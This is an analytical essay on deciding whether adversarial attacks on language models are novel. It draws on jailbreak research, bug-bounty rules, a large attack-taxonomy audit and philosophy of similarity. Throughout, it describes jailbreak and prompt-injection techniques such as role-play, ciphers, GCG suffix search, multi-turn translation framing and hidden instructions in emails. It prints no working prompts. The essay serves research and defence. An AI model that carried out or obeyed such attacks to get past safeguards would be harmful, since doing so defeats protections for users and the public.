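# How to Judge Whether an Adversarial Attack Is New or a Recombination of Known Ones

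## Adversarial attacks and why it matters which are new

An adversarial attack is an input, or a method for producing inputs, designed to make an AI system behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. Early attacks got spam past email filters. From 2013, many papers studied attacks on image classifiers, in which tiny changes to a picture could make the software mistake one object for another. Research has since shifted mostly to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) cites a curated collection of 258 papers, from 2022 to 2024, on jailbreaks alone.

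People who publish an attack often call it new. Critics often answer that it is a recombination, meaning that every working part was already in the prior record (the dated collection of known attacks) and only the arrangement has changed. Who is right can affect where money and research time go and how safe deployed products are.

### How the attacks and defences work

A language model learns from a huge amount of text, and some of what it learns is dangerous. Developers then train it to refuse certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. This training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still extract it.

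A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines this formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model would refuse, and applies a transformation T to get a new prompt, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's response fulfills P. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P) because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

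Nearly all the variety is in T. It can wrap the request in a fictional role, as the "Do Anything Now" prompt did in ChatGPT's early days. It can also put the request into code, spread it over a long conversation, or have a second language model rewrite it. Each of these is a technique, a method that can be reused in many different prompts. Jailbreaks also differ in reach. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works for many different requests, and nonuniversal if it works for only one or a few.

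Prompt injection places instructions in material a model reads, to make the model follow them instead of its user's. For example, a web page or email that an AI agent opens during a task might contain instructions to send private data to a stranger. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but software can also search for them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, a program called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG looks for a string of text that makes the model more likely to comply when a user adds it to a request. The strings often look like gibberish, and some that GCG found using small open models also worked on commercial chatbots.

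Developers train their models to resist attacks and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what goes into the model and what comes out. They also pay outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. Results vary. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find nonuniversal ones. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Stricter classifiers also block more harmless requests.

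The usual measure in all this is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. In July 2026, for instance, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported rates as high as 88% from tests in which Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. A success rate is handy for ranking attacks and nearly useless for deciding whether one is new. As Xu and colleagues point out, two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different vulnerabilities, and so call for different defences. (A vulnerability is the weakness in the system that a technique exploits.)

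### What hangs on a claim of novelty

The most practical question is whether existing defences can be expected to hold. A single reported attack can have serious consequences. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

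That 99% figure applies to only one technique. The classifier has a good chance of catching the next attack on Fable 5 if it is a rewording of Amazon's. If the attack exploits some other weakness, the figure doesn't predict whether the classifier will catch it. A defender who hears of a "new" attack therefore needs to know quickly which kind it is. In this case, people disagreed about whether there had been a jailbreak at all. The security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, read the report and concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that the model had done what it was meant to do.

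Finding a new attack can also earn money. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak" of its classifiers. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, accepts only original, previously unreported bugs. If two people report the same bug of medium severity or above within seven days, they split the payment. For a minor bug, the first person gets the full sum, the second gets half of it and the third gets a fifth. Such rules settle who came first, but not the harder question of how different a second report has to be before it stops being a duplicate.

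Other programmes use different criteria. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge, but its general safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. Google's programme also excluded them as of July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). 0DIN now requires a jailbreak to work across at least two of the boundaries it tests. Several of these buyers have therefore stopped paying for another prompt that works in only one place.

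A new attack isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, from July 2026, rates an attack on how far it takes someone beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily an attacker could get it. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for ease of access, so an old attack can rate as more severe than a new one.

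### Rando's case against most jailbreak papers

Novelty matters to researchers too, since it is much of what gets a paper published. Javier Rando, then at ETH Zurich, bluntly criticized how they have handled it in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Rando argues that jailbreak research has become a new ImageNet competition, in which researchers chase slightly higher success rates and their papers teach little about why models fail. (ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures on which teams competed for years to raise their accuracy scores.)

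Rando asks anyone starting a project to decide whether to look for a new vulnerability that helps people understand how the security of language models fails, or for a better attack on a known vulnerability. Most papers, according to Rando, do the second. They vary a method already known to work on a model and report that it now works 5% better. The most common case is role-play, where many papers present yet another fictional setting for the same harmful request. Rando adds that researchers still measure robustness with the original GCG rather than its marginally improved successors, which suggests that they don't need the improvements.

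The post says that a jailbreak paper at a main conference should break a model or defence that someone claims is robust, using requests that the developer's policies really forbid. It should not iterate on known vulnerabilities, because the field already knows that role-play and encodings work, and another story or cipher adds nothing. Showing that a small change gets an old attack past a patch also adds little, because everyone already knew that patches do not fix the underlying weakness. Rando calls this whack-a-mole. Finally, a paper should explore new threat models as products change, for example as they come to include models that take in images as well as text, or agents that act on a user's behalf.

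Rando's better example is the buffer overflow, a classic software flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. After a paper made the attack famous, the contributions that counted were defences and fundamentally new ways of exploiting the flaw, such as "return-into-libc" attacks. Researchers did not write hundreds more papers about further overflows.

Return-into-libc fits badly with the rule it is meant to support. It was a new way of exploiting a well-known vulnerability, so a strict reading of Rando's question would class it as uninteresting. GCG has the same problem. Rando credits it as a fundamentally new approach, but also says earlier work had already shown that manipulating the input can get past refusals. The favoured examples all seem to have changed what defenders had to do. Return-into-libc, for example, reuses code that is already in memory, so a defence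 that only stops injected code from running does not stop it. Whether an attack changes the defender's job is a reasonable test of novelty, but it is looser than asking whether the vulnerability is new, and two honest reviewers could apply it and disagree.

Rando reports several replies from colleagues. One is that authors judge the impact of their own work badly and tend to believe theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers have to do some of the judging. Rando accepts this but still thinks the self-questioning helps. Another is that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may one day lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see newcomers work on problems where their effort makes more difference. Some colleagues also said that systems are getting harder to break. Rando attributes most of that to closed products with many layers, and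 notes that people have broken all of them in some way.

Rando's post gives no tally to support the "most" in "most papers". A later audit, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), is consistent with the claim, since only roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks added anything to its taxonomy. But Rando's complaint is about what is academically interesting, and a company defending a product has other concerns. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers, and some combine several strategies. Few would satisfy Rando as conference papers, but professional testers evidently use old ideas as well as new ones, and defences have to cope with both.

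### Why nobody has an agreed standard

Part of the difficulty comes from the field itself. The position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) compares attacks on language models with older attacks on image classifiers. With images, researchers could agree on a limit, such as changing each pixel by no more than 8/255 of its range, and then count the classifier's mistakes. The limit was artificial, but it let them compare attacks on equal terms.

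Text has no such limit. Any input might produce harmful output, so researchers nearly always let the attacker write anything. This makes attacks hard to compare and allows trivial ones. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output without discovering anything. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear universal standard" for which inputs count as valid or novel.

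Success is also hard to measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers commonly ask another language model to judge. Many of these judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the response is harmless. A defence with a built-in filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, often to block a newly reported attack, so an outsider who tries to reproduce a result may be testing a different system. These problems make it very hard to check the claim that existing defences do not stop an attack, which is one of the best arguments an author can offer that the attack is new.

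In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a fixation on target metrics, without rigorous standard tests, led to a series of improvised defences, most of which later evaluations showed to be flawed.

The position paper gives some of the arguments against this pessimism. The problems may only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. The paper accepts that newer models resist the average attack better, but maintains that the worst case has barely improved. The title of the 2026 version, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, suggests a more pessimistic view. One supporting claim, that human attackers still beat automated search, is out of date because it rests on a 2024 study. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute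 produced a search method that CNAS describes as the strongest of its kind against closed models.

Rando and colleagues name two good reasons for publishing an attack, to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. Their most useful suggestion, though a modest one, is that authors say which reason they have in mind. An attack that combines known tricks to break a widely used product can expose a real security problem without advancing scientific understanding.

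### Two ways to get it wrong

One error is to call a reworded attack new. Researchers then spend months on a weakness they already understood, and a test suite can grow longer without covering anything more. Inconsistent naming makes this worse, since papers refer to GCG alone in 29 different ways. Researchers can also make this mistake about whole groups of attacks. Willison describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who trace prompt injection to a weakness they call role confusion, in which models judge whose words they are reading partly by the style of the text. When the researchers rewrote attacks in a different style but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If they are right, many injections that look unrelated may exploit the same weakness, and a large jump in success rate may come from phrasing alone.

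The opposite error is to dismiss a new weakness as familiar. A critic could easily have dismissed GCG this way, since Zou and colleagues said themselves that its three main elements had existed in very similar forms. They credited its reliability to the careful combination of those elements. In their tests on a 2023 model, GCG got the model to produce the exact target text in 88% of cases, against 25% for its closest predecessor. This error is probably the more dangerous of the two, because people who think they have seen an attack before will also think that their defences cover it.

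A reader of Townsend (2026), *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, could make either error. The August article reports a "new" technique that encrypts malicious instructions so that they stay hidden until the system decrypts them in an environment it trusts. By Rando's rule, this could be just another encoding. But if the attack works because the system trusts that environment's output, rather than because the model fails to recognise disguised text, defenders have a different weakness to fix.

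## Deciding what kind of novelty is claimed

Two people can agree on every fact about the encrypted prompts Townsend describes and still disagree about whether the attack is new, because one judges novelty by the encryption and the other by the system's trust in what it decrypts. Neither has explained why their criterion is the right one.

Philosophers and psychologists have argued about similarity for decades, and what they found applies to attacks too. Saying that an attack is similar to known ones conveys almost nothing unless the speaker also says in what respect it is similar.

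### Goodman's case against similarity

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". If two things are similar whenever they share a property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things have something in common, but if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. The natural compromise is to count shared properties and treat things as more alike the more they share.

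Counting shared properties also fails. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it, and any selection of things makes a class. Suppose there are only four attacks. Attacks a and b are role-play jailbreaks with different stories, c is a gibberish string that GCG found, and d is an email with hidden instructions for an AI agent. These attacks form 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty classes, and each pair shares exactly four of them, so the count gives no reason to pair a with b, as most people would.

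| Pair | Classes with both | With only the first | With only the second | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | {a,b}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,b,c,d} | {a}, {a,c}, {a,d}, {a,c,d} | {b}, {b,c}, {b,d}, {b,c,d} | {c}, {d}, {c,d} |
| a and d | {a,d}, {a,b,d}, {a,c,d}, {a,b,c,d} | {a}, {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,b,c} | {d}, {b,d}, {c,d}, {b,c,d} | {b}, {c}, {b,c} |
| Number | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

So a role-play jailbreak has exactly as much in common with the email as with another role-play jailbreak. A class that contains both members of a pair can include or exclude each of the other n − 2 things, so there are 2^(n−2) such classes, whichever pair one starts with. Among 20 attacks, any two share 262,144 classes.

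The physicist Satosi Watanabe had already published a version of this argument in 1969 that counts descriptions instead of lists, so it avoids the objection that {a,d} is just a list and not a real property. Suppose someone describes attacks by two yes-or-no features, role-play and cipher. This gives four possible kinds of attack: role-play only, cipher only, both and neither. Combining the features with "and", "or" and "not" gives 16 different descriptions, and any two attacks of different kinds share exactly four of them. For example, "uses role-play if and only if it uses a cipher" describes an attack that uses both tricks and also one that uses neither. The description is silly, but logic alone gives no reason to exclude it.

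Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, since by this count an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Later, in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe classed it with Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds as relativity that comes from logic and language. ("Grue" is Goodman's invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.)

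Goodman argued that counting only the important properties doesn't settle how similar two things are, because which properties are important changes with context and interest. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about who owns them. Similarly, if two glasses hold clear liquid and a third holds red, the clear ones look most alike. But if one of the clear liquids is hydrochloric acid and the red one is water with food dye, a thirsty person will group them differently. Defenders often need to look past appearance too, since two prompts that look alike may need different repairs.

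Naming the respect in which two attacks are similar solves the problem, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. "These attacks are similar in that both use role-play" means only that both use role-play. A critic who wants to make a checkable point can therefore just state the shared feature. If the critic says only that a new attack is similar to earlier ones, the claim can't be wrong, because any new attack will be like earlier ones in some way. Goodman makes the same point about the future, which will be like the past in some way whatever happens.

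### What survives the criticism

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take Goodman's criticism of similarity seriously but think the idea can be saved. Their main reply is that people don't choose respects at random, because comparing two things helps to fix them. In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as an object that could have three prongs or four. Students tended to say it had three prongs when it was shown beside a clearly three-pronged object, and four when it was shown beside a four-pronged one. On average, about 16 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing fitted the reading that its neighbour suggested, and about 5 fitted the other. They credit Goodman with calling similarity a chameleon, but prefer to think of two chameleons yoked together, which may behave in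 a more orderly way than one.

They also point out that Goodman's analysis misses that people use similarity to make inferences. Little follows from two things sharing one property, but if they share many, what is true of one may well be true of the other, including things nobody has checked. A defender who hears that a new attack closely resembles a blocked one wants to make this kind of inference.

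The prong experiment is a warning as well as a defence. An unfamiliar attack is often ambiguous, and a reviewer who reads it next to a famous role-play prompt may come to see it as role-play. I am extrapolating here from students looking at drawings, and when the drawings were unambiguous, the students mostly listed differences. Still, writing down how the attack works before looking for the most similar known attack is an easy precaution.

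Goodman's complaint about shifting importance also loses much of its force if the context is an explicit part of the measure. The psychologist Amos Tversky did this in 1977 with the contrast model. If A and B are the sets of features that someone has chosen to describe things a and b, their similarity is:

s(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here f measures how much a set of features matters. Shared features raise the score, and unshared features lower it. The weights θ, α and β set how much each part counts, and the context determines both the weights and f. Similarity therefore depends on context, but others can inspect how.

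The model fits novelty well because it need not be symmetrical. Let a be the new attack and b a known one. Features that the new attack adds should count heavily against similarity, so α should be large. Features of the old attack that the new one leaves out usually don't make it new, so β can be close to zero. (An exception would be an attack that is interesting because it works without something everybody thought it needed.)

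The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors repaired the idea differently, by replacing overall similarity with distances in separate spaces, such as one for colour and one for shape. Context determines which spaces matter. Measuring the distance between two embeddings amounts to choosing one such space.

### Blumson's ways out of the theorem

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), the philosopher Ben Blumson examines three ways to avoid Watanabe's result. One attributes the result to there being infinitely many possible descriptions. Blumson rejects this because the problem also appears in finite cases, such as the four attacks above.

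Another option is to deny that every description corresponds to a real property. This commonsense idea is surprisingly hard to turn into a general rule. If only properties that something actually has are real, there are still too many, and any two different things come out one-third alike. (In the table, the pair shares 4 of the 12 classes that contain at least one of its members.) If only the most specific descriptions are real, two different things never share a property, so every pair scores zero.

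David Armstrong's influential theory is a middle position between these extremes. Under it, "red and square" is a property if something is both, but "red or square" and "not red" are not properties. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this theory fails too. If something is red and square, then "red and square" is a property by Armstrong's rule. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which is an "or" of two properties. The theory rules that out unless the two are the same, so "red" must be the same property as "red and square". By the same reasoning, so must "square". Each thing therefore has at most one property, and different things again have nothing in common.

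Blumson's preferred solution is to keep all the properties and weight them. "Red and square" should weigh at least as much as "red", and "red or square" at most as much. A property's weight is 1 minus its "peculiarity". If nothing can be both X and Y, the peculiarity of "X or Y" is at least the sum of the peculiarities of X and Y. This allows "red or orange" to count for more than "yellow or purple" even if the four colours have equal weight. Blumson admits that infinitely many properties still pose difficulties, and leaves open whether the weights depend on people's interests, as Goodman thought, or on how the world is, as David Lewis thought.

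People who defend AI systems can leave that question open too, because they can weight a shared feature by how much it helps predict which defence will work. Blumson's treatment of "or" is also useful, because catalogues of attacks contain categories that are really long lists of alternatives. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit by researchers at Palo Alto Networks, found 60 categories that each hold at least ten distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, holds 126 attacks, and the auditors recommend splitting it into four. Two attacks with that label may have little else in common.

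### A form for the claim

Goodman wrote that "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled". A claim about an attack has several blanks, and it becomes checkable when someone fills them all:

> Attack A is new (or not new) at level L, against prior record R, under description D, by threshold t.

The level is the respect in which the attack is supposed to be new, such as its wording or the vulnerability it exploits.

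A novelty claim has to name the prior record because the nearest match depends on what else is in the comparison. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tversky asked people which country was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. People apparently grouped the countries by political system when the list included communist Poland and by geography when it included Norway. Similarly, a reviewer could notice different features of an attack when comparing it with a record full of role-play prompts than with a record full of ciphers. Records also have different gaps, so an attack that is new compared with published papers may already appear in a company's private bug reports.

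The description is what the person comparing attacks records about each one. It could be the full text, a one-line summary of how the attack works, or the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes the prompt). What counts as a repetition depends on the description. In Goodman's example, the order "Do that again" might mean to swat another fly or to repeat the same arm movement. Two performances of a symphony count as the same work because both follow the score, however different they sound. Attacks have no equivalent of a score, so someone has to choose the description. Almost every jailbreak counts as old under a summary as general as "persuades the model to comply", and as new under one that includes every plot detail.

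The threshold is how much an attack must differ from earlier ones to count as new. Sometimes it is a number. The software behind *Talk is (Not) Cheap* matched attack names to category names using a string similarity threshold of 0.75. This settled only 2.7% of cases. A language model judged another 95.2% by meaning, which left the threshold implicit. The wording of the question can also matter. Medin and colleagues report that people tended to pick the same shape whether asked which was more similar to a standard or which was more different from it. A reviewer asked how closely an attack resembles earlier ones might therefore reach a different verdict from one asked how much it adds.

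The audit marks an attack as novel if the paper presents it as its own contribution, so its estimate that roughly a fifth of reported attacks are novel mainly measures what authors claim, at whatever level of novelty each had in mind. The auditors reviewed 76 suspicious entries by hand and corrected 33, including five rediscoveries that gave no credit to the original. But if one paper wrongly claims an attack as new and no other paper contradicts it, the attack is still counted as novel.

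### Five levels of novelty

Rando distinguishes between a new vulnerability and a better attack on a known one. Dividing contributions into five levels allows a more exact classification.

| Level | What is compared | Two attacks are the same at this level if... |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The text of the prompt or conversation | They use the same or nearly the same words |
| Technique | The reusable way of attacking | Both use role-play, say, whatever the story |
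| Method of search | How the attacker found the prompt | The same procedure produced both |
| Vulnerability exploited | The weakness in the system | Repairing one weakness would stop both |
| Access or target | What the attacker must be able to do, and wants to achieve | They need the same access and seek the same result |

Novelty of wording is the easiest kind to achieve, since anyone can change the story in a role-play prompt. It can still get an attack past a filter that matches particular phrases.

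Researchers easily confuse a search method with the technique it finds, because the two often share a name. For this reason, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* records the search program GCG and the strings it finds as separate attacks. The paper also lists PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts to break another. PAIR was a new way of searching, but its prompts are classed under persuasion and deception, along with jailbreaks that people write by hand. A defender who already handles persuasive prompts well may not need a new defence against PAIR, although attacks may arrive faster and in greater numbers.

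Technique and vulnerability are harder to separate. The audit defines each class of technique by the defence that would stop it. Obfuscation, for example, covers attacks that would fail against a model able to decode every disguise, and persuasion covers those that would fail against a model immune to social manipulation. This is practical, but naming the technique then means assuming something about the vulnerability. When two language models sorted the same 200 attacks, they most often confused persuasion and obfuscation.

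The two models also disagreed more as the categories became narrower. They agreed on 94.5% of attacks when choosing among four targets, 80.5% when choosing among 24 combinations of target and technique, and 63.0% when choosing among all 507 categories. At the finest level, two human experts did only somewhat better, agreeing on 70.4% of 115 attacks. The auditors call their categories "design choices, not natural kinds". If a claim of novelty rests on a very narrow category, a second person may well put the attack in a different one.

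Anyone who claims that an attack exploits a new vulnerability also has to state how finely they are dividing the model's weaknesses. If all jailbreaks exploit one weakness, the model's failure to refuse, then no jailbreak is ever new at this level. But the audit describes work by Peng Zhang and Peijie Sun that separates a model's detection of harm from its refusal, and shows that an attacker who can alter the model's internals can disable each of them. Under that division, an attack that leaves detection working but stops the refusal might count as exploiting a different vulnerability from one that hides the harm.

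Success on another model is weak evidence of a new vulnerability. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. It found that transfer between two models depends on how similarly they represent harmless prompts and on how strong the jailbreak is on the original model. The researchers conclude that transfer comes from these shared representations rather than from incidental flaws. So an old jailbreak that works on a newly released model may be exploiting the same weakness as before.

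A new target can still require new defences. The audit describes OverThink, an attack that makes reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) while their answers stay correct. A classifier that checks answers for harmful content would find nothing wrong, but the company running the model would pay for the extra computing. The audit also distinguishes getting a model to write malicious code from getting an agent to run it. Filtering the model's output may prevent the first, but preventing the second requires limiting what the agent can do.

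A target may already be known even if a catalogue has no entry for it. The audit's grid has no entry for disrupting a service through images, audio or video, but its papers include altered video that makes a model produce more than 200 times as much output. The auditors had filed such attacks under neighbouring headings.

An attack can be new at one level and old at another. GCG's strongest claim to novelty was its search method, since getting harmful text out of a chatbot was already a familiar aim. OverThink's novelty is easiest to see in its target. A prompt injection that relies on role confusion could use new wording and a new technique to exploit a known vulnerability.

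### Attack T

An example makes the form easier to use; both the attack and the thresholds are invented. Attack T takes a request that a model would refuse, presents it as a translation exercise and spreads it over several turns. Its inventors wrote it by hand, need only an ordinary chat window and want the harmful text itself. Nobody disputes that this search method, access and target are old. That leaves three claims of novelty, all relative to the attacks published before T.

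- The wording claim: T is new in wording. The description is the full text of the conversation. The threshold is that T must be further from every earlier attack than rewordings of a single attack usually are from one another.
- The recombination claim: T is not new in technique. The description is a list of the components that T needs in order to work. The threshold is that every one of them must have a match in the record, so a single unmatched component refutes the claim.
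- The vulnerability claim: T is new in the vulnerability it exploits. The description is a list of which defences stop it. The threshold is that T must still succeed at least half as often as it does with no defence, even against defences that stop both known translation attacks and known multi-turn attacks.

The wording claim is the easiest to satisfy and the least interesting. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* already lists attacks spread over several turns and attacks that use translation, which supports the recombination claim, but the match on translation is doubtful. The known attacks translate a request into a language with little training data, so that the model's safety training may fail to recognise it. The audit files them under obfuscation. T uses translation as an excuse for handling the text, which is closer to the hypothetical and fictional settings that the audit files under persuasion.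 A critic could probably find a match in either category, but the choice matters because better recognition of rare languages would not defend against an excuse.

The vulnerability claim needs a different kind of evidence. Perhaps the model checks each turn separately and never checks the assembled request, and the exercise gives every turn an innocent purpose. If so, T might get past defences that handle each trick well on its own, even though both tricks are in the record. An author's vulnerability claim and a critic's recombination claim could then both be true.

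## Comparing an attack with the record of known attacks

Anyone who calls an attack new is comparing it with a record of earlier attacks, even if only the one in their memory. A proper comparison has five steps: choosing a cutoff date, collecting the attacks that were public by then, merging entries for the same attack under different names, assigning the new attack to a category, and examining whatever fits no category. A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the attack is new.

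*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, the Palo Alto Networks audit, did most of this work for the whole field, using at least six times as many papers as comparable surveys. Its figures are very useful, but several are easy to misread.

### Fixing a date and collecting the record

Whether an attack is new depends on what had already appeared on the day it first became public. Later work can't count against it, even if the reviewer read that work first.

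Preprints make it easy to misdate an attack. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, tested a jailbreak defence on attacks that were not in its training data, including FlipAttack, which reverses text. They describe FlipAttack as published in 2025, but their bibliography gives 2024, the same year as many of the attacks they trained on. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, avoid this problem by using the date an attack first became publicly available and noting its formal publication date separately. They developed their method for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

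Academic papers are only part of the record. Maple and colleagues also searched code repositories and online lists, because several important jailbreaks circulated among practitioners before anyone published them. The audit's record covers only English-language preprints from one database, maintained by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models.

The auditors checked how much this left out by looking at the references of an independent survey. Only 8 of the 26 attack papers there that fell within the database's scope were in the audit's collection, but the taxonomy included all the techniques from the other 18 because papers in the collection had discussed them. This is reassuring about well-known attacks, but a survey cites only attacks that somebody noticed, and a forum post that nobody cited could still show that an attack isn't new.

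The auditors also checked 100 of their software's attributions for older attacks. The software had named the right source for 72 and the wrong one for 14, and the other 14 had no clear originator. In many of the wrong attributions, the attack began in an online community, but the software credited the first academic paper about it. A reviewer who relied on those attributions would date the attacks too late and might accept a later copy as new.

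### Merging the names

The audit began with 932 papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched them for attacks on models in use, as opposed to attacks on their training, and found none in 69. The other 863 contained 6,366 mentions of attacks, which the auditors merged into 2,521 groups. GCG is the extreme case, with 29 names across 376 papers. AutoDAN, another program that searches for jailbreaks, has 11 names across 259 papers.

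A reviewer who merges too few attack names may mistake a renamed attack for a new one, while merging too many hides real differences between attacks. The auditors wrote more than 50 sets of variant names by hand and added rules to stop the software from merging a broad label with the specific attacks it covers. For example, GCG is one of many "gradient-based" attacks, so the software must not treat the two names as synonyms.

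To check what Gemini had missed, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. Gemini had found 76 of them, a recall of 89.4%, and had invented none. All nine misses were lesser-known attacks, even though the papers described them as fully as famous ones in the same paragraph. This bias is a problem for judging novelty, because a reviewer is more likely to need help finding an obscure precedent than remembering GCG.

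### Novel mentions and novel attacks

The audit's novelty labels rest on what papers claim about their own attacks, and the auditors corrected 33 of them. Five were the uncredited rediscoveries, 15 were generic labels, such as the name of a whole category, nine were duplicates from the same paper, and four were different attacks with the same name. After the corrections, 1,133 of the 2,521 groups (45%) kept the label "novel". This is an upper bound, since it still includes any false claims that no other paper contradicted.

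The audit's better-known figure, about 18%, is the share of attack mentions in which a paper presented the attack as its own (1,173 of 6,366). Most mentions are of old attacks that a paper cites or uses for comparison, so the figure falls each time another paper discusses GCG, even if the number of new attacks stays the same. The figure therefore doesn't show that about a fifth of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy", which is how the auditors interpret it.

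Most of these "novel" attacks also don't extend the taxonomy. Only 401 of its 507 categories contain any attacks, so at most 401 attacks can have been the first in their category. Another 41 matched no category, which leaves about 690 of the 1,133 that must have joined a category that already had a member. This is stronger evidence than the 18% figure for Rando's complaint that most jailbreak papers vary known methods, though some of the categories are very broad.

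The choice of denominator also changes which areas look inventive. The auditors note that methods of searching for attacks have the lowest novelty rate, 11%, and conclude that researchers there have moved from discovery to refinement. The results differ when the same novelty claims are divided by the number of distinct attacks.

| Category | Novelty claims per 100 mentions | Novelty claims per 100 distinct attacks |
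|---|---|---|
| Methods of searching for attacks | 11 | 55 |
| Jailbreaking | 22 | 47 |
| Prompt injection | 31 | 55 |
| Service disruption | 34 | 45 |
| Information disclosure | 40 | 48 |
| Interfering with how a model generates text | 41 | 55 |

Counting each attack once, rather than once per mention, moves search methods from last place to joint first and removes most of the apparent difference between the categories. Search methods scored badly per mention because papers cite GCG and AutoDAN so often.

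### What fits nowhere

Reviewers differ in how strictly they assign categories. Two experts checked 115 of the audit's classifications, and one accepted 92% of the software's choices while the other accepted only 72%. In most of their disagreements, the stricter expert wanted a more specific category. The two experts agreed more often on the 24 broad combinations of target and technique (86.1%) than on the 507 fine categories (70.4%). A strict reviewer will tend to find more novelty, because an attack is less likely to match a narrow category.

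Attacks that match nothing in the record are the most interesting for this purpose. The audit had 161 of them, about 6% of the total, which the auditors reviewed by hand and dropped. Papers had presented 41 of these as novel. Of those 41, about 15 were umbrella terms such as "semantic manipulation", roughly eight concerned training or were otherwise out of scope, five attacked systems other than language models, and five were tests or metrics. The last eight or so were borderline, and several of those were known attacks under other names. The auditors concluded that none of the 161 was a new type missing from their taxonomy.

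The auditors were unlikely to find one, because they developed the categories from the same papers, adjusted the boundaries until the attacks fitted, and chose a grid of targets and techniques that was "collectively exhaustive over the corpus". They also added two categories after the software had finished classifying. The auditors say they designed the hierarchy independently of the software, which is a reasonable safeguard against the software's quirks, but the taxonomy still depends on the papers.

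The instructions also favoured a match. Gemini could answer that no category fitted, but otherwise had to pick the closest. With broad categories, something is nearly always close enough. Of the 126 attacks in the category for altered images, papers had called 40 novel, and the category for GCG holds another 67 attacks. A new type of attack would be more likely to end up in one of these than among the leftovers, which were the only place the auditors looked for one. (A description loose enough to fit everything causes the same trouble in other methods.)

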